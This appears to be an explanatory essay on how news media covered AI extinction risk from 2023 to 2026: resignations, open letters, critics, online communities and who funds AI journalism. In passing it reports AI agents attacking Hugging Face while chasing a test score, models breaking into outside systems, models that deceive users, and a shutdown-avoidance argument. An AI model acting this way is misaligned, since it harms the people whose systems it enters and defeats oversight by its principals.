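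Hinton corrected the report on Twitter the same day. He thought the reporter, Cade Metz, had implied that he left to criticise Google. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he had actually left so that he could discuss the dangers without considering how this affected Google, which he thought had "acted very responsibly". Metz's implication had some basis, because his article also reported that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction quotes a later message in which Hinton praised the newspaper's reporters and described his tweet as "just correcting a nuance".

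When people leave a company and then give a warning, they appear to be accusing the company, and reporters naturally ask what it did wrong. Hinton, however, was concerned that the technology was improving faster than he had expected, whoever built it. If Google had behaved badly, better management might solve the problem, but his argument implied that the problem would remain even if every company behaved as well as he thought Google had.

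Hinton's departure reopened an older dispute. Gebru had left Google in December 2020 after managers objected to *Stochastic Parrots*. She says Google fired her, while Google said she resigned. Her exit was also an insider's warning that made news around the world, but it concerned bias and the environmental impact of large models. When CNN asked Hinton in May 2023 why he had not supported Google's earlier critics, he replied that their concerns were less existentially serious than his. Gebru's supporters objected that a warning about hypothetical machines now had more prestige than one about products already in use.

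### The 22-word statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, suggested using a single sentence because he thought it would attract broader agreement than a letter. Each additional paragraph in a letter is something else a potential signatory may reject.

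The statement was signed by Hinton, Bengio, more than 100 professors of AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bill Gates and Altman both signed, although Gates had declined to sign the pause letter, on the grounds that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem, and Altman had criticised it. According to a note published with the statement, people found it difficult to speak up about the most extreme risks, and the organisers hoped to change this. Researchers who feared ridicule could now point to several hundred respected signatories.

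The sentence was easy to accept because it didn't specify how AI might cause extinction, how likely this was, when it might happen or what anyone should do about it. It also didn't mention alignment or loss of control, so someone worried only about terrorists using AI to design a virus could sign it as sincerely as Hinton did. People who agreed that the risk should be a global priority could still favor a ban, more research funding, or faster work at their own company because they thought it was the most careful, so an executive could sign and still approve a larger training run.

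News reports emphasised the executives rather than the professors, so critics mainly asked why people would warn that their own product might kill everyone and then go on building it. Some commentators suspected that the executives wanted publicity, or rules that would burden smaller competitors. Gebru objected to hearing about the risk from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, responded to a different complaint, that the statement ignored existing problems. He listed bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among the urgent risks and said that societies could manage several at once.

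### A prohibition and a book

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which was also short but again made a demand. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. More than 134,000 people have signed it, including Hinton and Bengio as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the 2023 statement, did not sign this one.

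The new wording fixed a weakness of the pause letter, which had defined its limit by GPT-4. That limit would have looked arbitrary by then, since OpenAI had released GPT-5 and the predicted catastrophe had not occurred. A ban on superintelligence does not depend on any particular product, but it leaves open how anyone would know that a system in training was about to become superintelligent.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. The title states the whole thesis, including the condition that the White House reporter had left out, and is short enough to fit in a headline. The book also explains the steps that the TIME article had skipped. Developers train an AI until it performs well rather than writing its goals directly, so they cannot be sure what goals it has acquired. Yudkowsky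 and Soares argue that a superhuman system with slightly wrong goals would have reasons to take the resources that people need to live, and that people would be unable to stop it. Most of the serious disagreement is about whether training has to go that badly and whether a first failure would be total.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He was little known outside the companies. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said they were racing towards AI that could improve itself and "gambling with our lives".

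International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* described another line as "the one that traveled": Coxon's report that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the ...". Coxon was repeating what he had heard from colleagues. He added that it was not a marketing stunt and that many executives spoke more mildly in public than in private.

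Coxon's accusation was narrower than many summaries of it. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure of competition, but had not called it fake. Researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that a company under such pressure would cut corners.

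Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then replied, "Jacob is correct here." He personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". He also said that current models were not an extinction threat. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account.

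Others strengthened Hubinger's claims as they repeated them. Stanciuc described him as a serving executive who had spoken "unprompted", although Hubinger was replying to Coxon. Stanciuc also turned "not clearly on track" into a statement that the company was not on a path to a plan at all. The 10 percent figure was a personal judgement, not the output of a model or a survey, but it was still remarkable for a serving head of alignment research to publish it.

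By Wednesday the post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. The number of readers was certainly smaller than the number of views, because one user can see a post several times and scroll past it each time, but nobody outside X knows how much smaller.

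Reporters then examined Coxon himself. He told Axios that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, however. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* noted that he had a Wikipedia article by Wednesday, the day after his post.

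He had room to be more precise on television. He told CNN's Anderson Cooper that there was no risk of extinction "right now" because current models, though they might seriously damage infrastructure, were not intelligent enough to outsmart humanity. He feared a system that improved itself faster than people could supervise it, and suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He was more alarming in other interviews, telling the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

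At the end of that week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

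Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that Amodei had repeated Coxon's diagnosis without naming him and differed only about the remedy. Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to employees' and the right to publish unfavourable findings. Slowing down would depend on agreement with competitors and then with other governments. Infobae commented that being monitored is not the same as slowing down. Amodei might reply that nobody can trust an agreement to slow down without a way to verify it, which is why he put the evaluators first.

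Coxon's resignation may have affected the date of Amodei's essay more than its contents, because the idea was older. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, had already signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI.

Altman and Musk soon supported Amodei, and the story became one of rival executives agreeing. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Altman had also promised to admit evaluators, while Musk had written only "Dario is right." It also described the Hugging Face break-in as an agent misbehaving in a joint project between the two companies, but there was no joint project, and Hugging Face was the victim. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making the risks worse, but asked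 why the industry should be allowed to police itself, especially when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public.

### Why Coxon's warning spread

Other people had resigned with similar warnings, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared how many views they drew. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril, which drew about one million views in 48 hours. Coxon was junior to Leike and far less distinguished than Hinton, and his argument was not new.

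Two differences from 2023 stand out, but neither explains the response alone. Coxon was unknown, which made him harder to dismiss as a celebrity with a cause, but Sharma had been little known as well. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had also broken into outside systems during tests that summer, whereas in 2023 Hinton had to ask people to imagine such things. But the employees' letter of July also followed the Hugging Face attack and had much more senior signatories, yet it caused far less excitement.

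Colleagues also confirmed what Coxon said. After most resignations, the company responds and readers have to decide whether to believe a former employee or a spokesman. In this case, the person responsible for alignment research publicly agreed with the critic. That probably prolonged the coverage and made the story harder to deny. It is less likely to have caused the post's initial spread, since Hubinger and the others were reacting to a post that was already attracting attention.

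Lichtenberg adds two explanations. The first is that by September 2026 many Americans disliked the industry for other reasons, above all its data centres and their effect on electricity bills, and were ready to believe bad things about it. The second is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so more of them repeat it. Whether a cascade begins can depend on chance, such as which accounts share the post first. Because false warnings can spread this way as easily as true ones, the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was more right than Sharma.

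A single case isn't enough to separate these causes. A sensible guess is that the incidents and the public mood made a surge of attention like this likely, and that luck had a good deal to do with Coxon being at the center of it.

### The researchers who disagreed

Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major gave the fullest early reply to the pause letter, in a statement published on 31 March by Gebru's DAIR Institute (2023). They argued that harm from AI follows from the acts of people and companies, and that talk of "powerful digital minds" hides this by making the software seem responsible. Such talk, they added, also encourages people to trust chatbots too much. The harms that concerned them were the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, synthetic media that reproduce oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

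They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and making companies accountable for what their products generate. They also wanted people already affected to have a say, such as gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and migrants under automated surveillance at borders. They rejected the letter's assumption that society must adapt to whatever the laboratories build, arguing that the race was a series of decisions made for profit and that regulation could change those decisions.

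Much of this is compatible with the letter. The letter also asked for watermarks, liability and decisions that did not rest with "unelected tech leaders", and the DAIR statement agreed with some of its recommendations. The statement's claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms was too strong, since the letter's first question was about propaganda. But the statement was right that the letter contained nothing about the exploitation of workers or the taking of data. The Future of Life Institute replied that it too found present harms deeply concerning and that the two sets of problems were not mutually exclusive. Determining whether news coverage treats them as competing concerns would require counting articles.

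In 2023 LeCun argued on technical grounds that language models could not plan or understand the physical world, that nobody had a design for an AI as clever as a dog, and that it was therefore too early to discuss how to make superhuman AI safe. He also thought that intelligence does not create a desire to dominate. In his view, people have that desire because they evolved as social animals, and engineers could leave it out of AI and build in limits instead.

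Russell had answered the last point in an earlier exchange with LeCun. He argued that a machine sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it a love of power, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit Russell's account better, since they were pursuing a test score. The claim that it was too early also looks weaker now that models can carry out long tasks and break into computer networks without help, though it was reasonable in 2023. Amodei, who signed the extinction statement, now writes that a pause "made little sense" then, because studying alignment on such weak models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

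Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who was not involved in Margaret Mitchell's campaign against the letter, has long questioned the idea of a machine that is brilliant at reaching its goal but too stupid to see that people did not mean it to destroy them. She argues that real intelligence includes an understanding of human purposes. The usual reply is that a system may understand what people want without being trained to care, as with some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In 2026 Mitchell focused on language. In a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times, she wrote that the field had always applied words like "thinking" and "understanding" too freely to computer processing, and that talk of rogue agents escaping from cages was the latest example.

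The same column quotes Michael Vermeer, a security researcher at the RAND Corporation, who says estimates such as Hubinger's are "better understood as prophecies" than as forecasts, because each depends on assumptions about future events that nobody can test. He and his colleagues had examined how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule it out, but found that anyone attempting it would have to overcome major constraints. Vermeer's objection is a good reason not to treat 10 percent as a measurement, and it applies equally to estimates near zero.

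Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, signed the pause letter even though he is one of the best-known critics of claims about what language models can do. He said that spring that AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent, because unreliable systems used by millions of people could do great harm through misinformation or crime. He thought extinction unlikely and wanted more attention given to catastrophes short of it. Reporters who assume that sceptics of AI's abilities are unworried about its risks will misrepresent his views.

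These researchers had public platforms too. Marcus testified to the US Senate beside Altman in May 2023. The next month, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell had equal time against Bengio and Tegmark at the Munk Debates in Toronto, on whether AI research poses an existential threat. LeCun and Mitchell won over a few percent of the audience, though nearly two-thirds still thought that it did. More often, reporters quoted the critics in reply to somebody else's warning. The critics had no news event of their own to offer, because a researcher who believes that AI will not cause extinction has no reason to resign over it. The Reuters story was an exception, and it came about because the letter had cited people who disagreed with it.

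## Online communities, funders and companies behind the coverage

In the spring of 2023, reporters explaining warnings about AI often needed arguments, vocabulary and an expert by the end of the day. Small online communities had been developing the arguments and vocabulary for more than a decade, and press officers at AI companies could find an expert. A new charity, backed by donors who feared advanced AI, had also begun paying some reporters' salaries.

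### LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a website for essays on how to reason well. He thought AI was the most important thing to reason well about, and the site became the main public place for arguing about alignment. Readers vote posts up or down, and votes from people whose own writing has scored well count for more. The Effective Altruism Forum runs on the same software and shares many of its authors. It serves the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them settled on reducing existential risk from AI.

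People who find the subject silly have little reason to join either site, so a high score mainly shows that a post convinced people who were already interested.

Some LessWrong writers made their arguments in the press themselves. Yudkowsky's TIME article condensed reasons he had posted on LessWrong in June 2022 as a long list of "lethalities". Statistics also reached the press, but without important qualifications. In 2022 Katja Grace, who runs a research group called AI Impacts and writes on LessWrong, surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In March 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors wrote in the New York Times that half of more than 700 researchers put the chance of extinction, or something similarly bad, at 10 percent or more. The 700 were everyone who had answered any part of the survey, about 17 percent of those invited.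 Only 162 had answered the question that produced the figure, and a differently worded question about extinction had a median answer of 5 percent.

The "shoggoth" reached the same newspaper five months after it was first posted. In H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, a shoggoth is a huge, shapeless creature with many eyes. On 30 December 2022 a Twitter user called Tetraspace posted a drawing of two of them. The first was labelled GPT-3. The second wore a small smiley-face mask and stood for the same model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The joke was that this training had changed the model's outward behaviour, while nobody knew what was underneath.

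Other users redrew the picture, LessWrong writers adopted it, and Musk posted a version in February. When Roose published his conversation with Sydney that month, an AI researcher congratulated him on having glimpsed the shoggoth. Roose explained the image to Times readers on 30 May 2023, the day the 22-word statement on extinction came out. Tetraspace told him that the creature was not supposed to be evil, and that Lovecraft's monsters are dangerous because they are indifferent to people. Roose reported this, but without his column, a drawing of a monster in a mask suggests malice. It also implies that a model has a hidden nature of its own before it is trained as an assistant. A sceptic would say that such a model has no hidden nature and merely continues whatever text it receives, in any voice.

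Another Roose column that December was about "P(doom)", LessWrong slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The term is convenient for reporters because they can ask anyone for an estimate and compare the answers. The comparison is often meaningless because one person may count only human extinction while another counts any permanent loss of control, and few say by what date.

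### The dispute over seeking attention

Many people on these sites had long avoided publicity. They feared that reporters would turn their arguments into Terminator stories, that campaigning would antagonise the AI researchers they hoped to persuade, and above all that telling the world how powerful AI might become would make more people want to build it. Altman gave some evidence for this last fear in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind find funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

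Altman may have been teasing a critic. Even if he was right, the founders of DeepMind (2010) and OpenAI (2015) came across these ideas through blogs, books and conversations. The episode is a better argument against pitching AI risk to rich technologists than against explaining it in a newspaper.

Grace made the best-known case for a change of approach in "Let's think about slowing down AI", posted three weeks after the release of ChatGPT. She found it odd that people who thought AI might kill everyone spent so little time discussing whether to build it more slowly. They tended to assume that nobody can stop a profitable technology, and she replied with examples such as human cloning, which researchers have largely avoided. They also assumed that countries and companies were in an arms race that each had to win. Grace argued that if the winner would probably lose control of the AI, winning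 is no better than losing, and a player who understands this has no reason to race. She also thought that ordinary people could follow the argument, so it was worth trying to persuade them.

Her argument about the race works only if the competitors share her estimate of the danger. An executive who puts the chance of disaster at 2 percent may still prefer to win. Her side therefore had a reason to seek publicity, which might change such estimates.

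Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, was more cautious in a January 2023 post about which messages to spread. He worried that a government that heard only that AI would be enormously powerful might decide to get it first. He preferred messages that were harder to misuse, such as why an AI might behave well in tests and badly afterwards, though these are hard to fit in a headline.

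After the pause letter, the decision was no longer up to the forums. By September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum was holding an organised debate about a pause, and its contributors disagreed about tactics as much as about risk. Holly Elmore, who soon led PauseAI's American branch, argued for protests and public campaigning, because polls already showed support for caution and private access to companies had achieved little. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would backfire, because alignment researchers learn by experimenting on capable models and companies would stockpile chips and then leap ahead when the pause ended. In January 2024 Yudkowsky's own institute announced that it would now put policy and communications before its technical research.

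### PauseAI and the accelerationists

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job as a chief executive on hold in May 2023 to found PauseAI. The group wants an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, and a halt to training the most powerful general AI systems until developers can guarantee their safety. It held its first protest that month outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and Politico called the protesters a "rag-tag group". Members also demonstrated at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and in thirteen countries before the second summit in May 2024.

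The protests were small, but even a few people with placards give a reporter a photograph and a quotation, which a LessWrong post does not. The group gains members from the coverage, but journalists may write about the protesters instead of their argument. Wired's story on the May 2024 protests was largely about the participants' disagreements over tactics.

The opposing movement began on Twitter in 2022 and called itself effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in mockery of effective altruism. Its best-known account was Beff Jezos. In December 2023 Forbes identified the account's owner as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and was starting an AI hardware company. Verdon describes economic growth and intelligence as continuations of the physical process by which living things capture energy, and thinks attempts to control that process centrally are both futile and dangerous.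 The physics is hard to take seriously as a guide to policy. Accelerationists also argue, without relying on the physics, that delaying AI delays any medicines it might help discover, and that a body with the power to halt AI everywhere would have alarming power over everything else.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought the movement's ideas to a larger audience in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, which listed "existential risk" among its enemies. His firm invests in AI companies and would lose money if governments slowed them down.

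The two movements made it easy for the press to present the debate over AI as a contest between doomers and accelerationists. This framing left out people such as Gebru, who thinks both sides exaggerate what AI can do.

### The experts reporters quote

Most news stories about AI before ChatGPT had little to do with either movement. Nielsen reviewed the research in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* (May 2024) and concluded that coverage tended to follow industry and take its claims at face value. Nearly 60 percent of the British articles in Brennen's 2018 study concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Canadian researchers found much the same, and a review of 30 studies found that coverage was mostly positive about AI and emphasized economics. Technologists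 who complained to Nielsen about endless stories of killer robots were therefore wrong about the coverage as a whole, at least until 2022.

In the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), Brennen and three colleagues counted how often since 1980 114 major news outlets had mentioned each of the 150 most-cited AI scholars in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. Ten people accounted for 76.9 percent of mentions of the British group, and ten for 70 percent of mentions of the American group. More than half of the scholars in each group had never been mentioned. The researchers found no statistical relationship between how often other scientists cited a scholar and how often journalists mentioned them.

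The 16 percent of the scholars who had ties to industry received 64.8 percent of the mentions. This may be because companies have bigger press offices than universities, or because companies hire academics who are already famous.

The interviews suggest that much of the concentration arises because reporters tend to quote people who have already been quoted, whoever pays them. A British technology journalist said that once reporters find somebody who speaks well, they stick with that person for too long. A tabloid reporter admitted taking quotations from other outlets' stories and writing new articles around them.

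The method leaves out anyone without an academic post, including Yudkowsky and Musk. Musk was mentioned in 12 percent of the articles in the 2018 study, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. An industry tie is also a poor guide to what an expert will say about extinction. Hinton and LeCun each combined a university post with a job at a technology company, and they disagree completely about extinction.

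### Whether companies spread fear for profit

Industry supplies many of the sources for this coverage, and it might also be behind the alarm. Bode (2026) made this charge in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, two weeks after Coxon's resignation. He wrote that doomsday talk helps companies overstate what their software can do, prepares the ground for protectionist laws, distances executives from their own bad choices and distracts the public from other harms. Bode weakened his case by attacking a claim Coxon had not made, that software had become "hyper-sentient". But the commercial motives he describes are plausible and worth testing.

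The advertising motive has a precedent. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it might be misused to produce fake news, and got headlines around the world for a program that few people would otherwise have heard of. It released the full model nine months later. However, Altman had no AI product to advertise when he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in a blog post of February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI. OpenAI also didn't behave later as if it welcomed frightening stories. By late 2025 the company and its allies were trying to make media coverage of their industry less negative, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025).

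Andreessen made the argument about regulation in June 2023 with an economist's phrase, "Baptists and bootleggers". American Baptists supported bans on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers supported them because they made money selling it illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely worry about AI, and the bootleggers are AI executives who want protection from competitors. The comparison is useful because executives can profit from regulation even if the people worried about AI are sincere.

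Companies' lobbying is easier to check than their motives. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Rich companies can get a licence more easily than newcomers can, so this fits the charge that AI companies want regulation that protects them from competitors. But TIME reported a month later that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 against classing general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train. Google and Meta also opposed it. In 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws, and Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

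OpenAI fought strict rules as they came closer, which a company that had spread fear to get such rules would not have done. Its record better fits the accusation that it wanted credit for asking for regulation without being regulated. It is also possible that Altman changed his mind or disliked the particular bills.

Anthropic has been more consistent. After winning amendments to SB 1047, it said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and in September 2025 it endorsed a milder California law, SB 53. The next month David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused it of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. SB 53's stricter duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which is evidence against the idea that Anthropic supported it to crush small competitors. But the law mainly requires companies to publish safety plans and report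 serious incidents, and Anthropic already published such plans, so it had little to lose by supporting the law. Anthropic has also lobbied for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back Chinese rivals. The policies it says it believes in are usually also in its interest, so its lobbying doesn't show which motive is behind it. Support for a rule that hurt Anthropic more than its competitors would be much better evidence that it is sincere.

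### Who pays for AI journalism

AI companies also give money to the press. In 2023, OpenAI promised $5 million to help local newsrooms try out AI, plus up to $5 million in credits for its own software, according to its *Partnership with American Journalism Project to support local news*. OpenAI and Microsoft backed a second programme the following year, according to Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program for big-city dailies* (2024). Google pays for extra rights to the content of publishers including CNN and the Financial Times, and TheWrap's *AI Is Paying for News, but at What Price?* puts the number of participating publications at more than 400. These arrangements give publishers a financial interest in companies that their reporters cover, though none of them pays for reporting about AI.

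The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which started in 2022, pays for reporting about AI. The center's *Fellowship* describes a current program of three months of training followed by nine months as a reporter in a newsroom, with a salary of between $75,000 and $135,000. Past hosts include TIME, CBS News and MIT Technology Review. The offer is attractive to newsrooms that have been laying off staff.

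Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists $25,993,457 in donations to Tarbell since 2022. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, provided 89 percent of it. The foundation manages the giving of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and is the largest funder associated with effective altruism. Tallinn provided another 8 percent. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, so Tarbell's critics see a commercial interest as well as an ideological one.

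The Future of Life Institute gave less than 1 percent of Tarbell's funding, but its donation caused the first public dispute. In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had issued legal threats to non-profits that criticised it. The institute was one of the groups in the story. Tani reported that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, and that NBC quietly added a disclosure. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that OpenAI was attacking the reporting instead of addressing its findings. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and the Verge's parent company said the newsrooms' own editors supervise the fellows. An executive at another host outlet thought OpenAI was looking for a conspiracy instead of examining itself.

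OpenAI's complaint, as far as Tani reported it, did not dispute the story's facts, but the company was right about the disclosure. Readers should know when a group in a story helps pay its writer, even if the payment is small and the story is true.

In August, Briceno (2026), in *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*, named TIME and the Verge as outlets that did not tell readers about Tarbell's funding. The following month TIME published "The AI Tipping Point", a cover story in which Harry Booth, Naomi Nix and Billy Perrigo imagined AI improving itself beyond anyone's control. Townhall (2026), a conservative site, wrote that Booth and Perrigo were affiliated with Tarbell and that TIME had reportedly not disclosed this. It also reproduced a post on X claiming that Moskovitz "controlled" Tarbell and that Tarbell paid journalists to insert doomer stories into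 prominent outlets.

The evidence for those stronger claims is weak. A large donor has influence, but Coefficient Giving says it takes no part in coverage decisions, and Tarbell says it never directs assignments or angles. Two weeks before the accusation, TIME (2026) told its staff in a memo that Booth, who joined in 2024, was becoming a staff writer, and listed Perrigo among its correspondents. The memo doesn't mention Tarbell, so it doesn't show who had paid either of them or when. A Tarbell placement lasts nine months, with a possible extra year, so if Booth arrived as a fellow in 2024, that funding had probably ended or was about to end when the cover appeared. A past fellowship is still worth disclosing on an author's page, but it is a weaker conflict of interest than a current salary.

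Tarbell's critics have also looked at what the fellows write. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the 2025 group's articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. Nearly all its examples concern present harms, including chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and the energy that data centres use. Only one, the tendency of some models to mislead users while pursuing their own ends, is clearly about alignment. The review did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, who may have written about the same things.

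*Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*, a hostile essay from November 2026, makes a better objection. It accepts that Tarbell doesn't dictate copy but argues that Tarbell doesn't need to, because "choosing who gets to be the reporter" is the most important editorial decision. According to the Washington Examiner, Tarbell states on its website that it judges applicants on journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment". But when it recruited its 2025 fellows among effective altruists, it described the ideal applicant as someone concerned about the potential risks of advanced AI. That is a preference about beliefs, even if many people share the belief. Host newsrooms also interview the candidates, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

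The essay's main example is less convincing. It describes articles connected with Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that four fellows at four outlets published on the same day as "one message". By its own description, one article was about the chip war and another was a profile of someone else. Reporters on the same beat also often write about its biggest story on the same day.

Some of Tarbell's supporters also have an interest in the coverage. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom journalists often interview about AI misbehaviour, recommended a $10,000 grant to Tarbell in 2025. He wrote on Manifund that Tarbell's fellows came to him better prepared than their senior colleagues, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors. He is well placed to judge their accuracy, but he was also helping to fund reporters who use him as a source.

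Tarbell publishes a newsletter, Transformer, which is more open about its outlook than most publications. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) says the newsletter believes that AI which radically reshapes society may be close and may pose society-wide risks. It names Coefficient Giving as the main funder and promises that Transformer will disclose the relationship whenever it reports on a funder. A Tarbell fellow's article in a general newspaper has no such statement unless the newspaper adds one.

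Like Tarbell, the Pulitzer Center is a charity that pays reporters and has a view about AI. It funds journalism around the world and gives its AI fellows up to $25,000 each to investigate surveillance, government use of AI and data centre construction. The center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) accuses technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". Critics who object in principle to donors with opinions funding journalism should object to this programme too.

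Tarbell is now moving from funding individual reporters to funding whole projects. In October 2026 it pledged $10 million for AI coverage by the end of 2027. Editor and Publisher's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (2026) lists $250,000 for a reporting desk at NPR, the American public broadcaster, and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by Casey Newton and Kevin Roose. Roose had introduced Times readers to Sydney, the shoggoth and p(doom) more than two years earlier, so his interest in the subject did not come from this grant, but the grant gives him more time and a larger staff to pursue it.

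## How AI coverage changed after ChatGPT

Critics of AI news disagree about what is wrong with it. Nielsen thinks most of it is too positive and too close to industry. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* makes the opposite complaint. Its author, who had written a book about the backlash against social media companies, thought the panic about AI was far more extreme. One journalist told the author that the reactions differed because people do not see an existential risk in every transformative technology.

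Each side can cite many articles that support its view. Content analysis is a fairer test because researchers choose which articles to include before they know the results. Several teams have analyzed coverage from the months around ChatGPT's launch. They agree that coverage grew enormously, and those that compared coverage before and after the launch found that it became more negative. They disagree about whether it was negative overall, largely because they looked at different outlets and counted different things.

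### How much the coverage grew

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) is the most detailed comparison. It compares articles from the six months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with articles from the six months after, using 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. Eight of the sites are American, five British and five Indian, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. The study excludes sites that require a subscription, such as the New York Times, which earlier studies had relied on heavily, so its sample is probably closer to what most people read.

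Without duplicates, the dataset contained 5,846 articles that mentioned AI. The monthly average rose from 132 before ChatGPT's launch to 842 after it, a 6.4-fold increase. The paper's abstract gives a tenfold increase, which doesn't match these figures. Mentions of AI per article also rose, from an average of 8.8 to 11.8, so AI was probably the main subject of more articles.

The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent results and so exaggerate the growth in coverage. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles came from the first six months, which would mean Fox increased its coverage about a hundredfold if the search results were representative.

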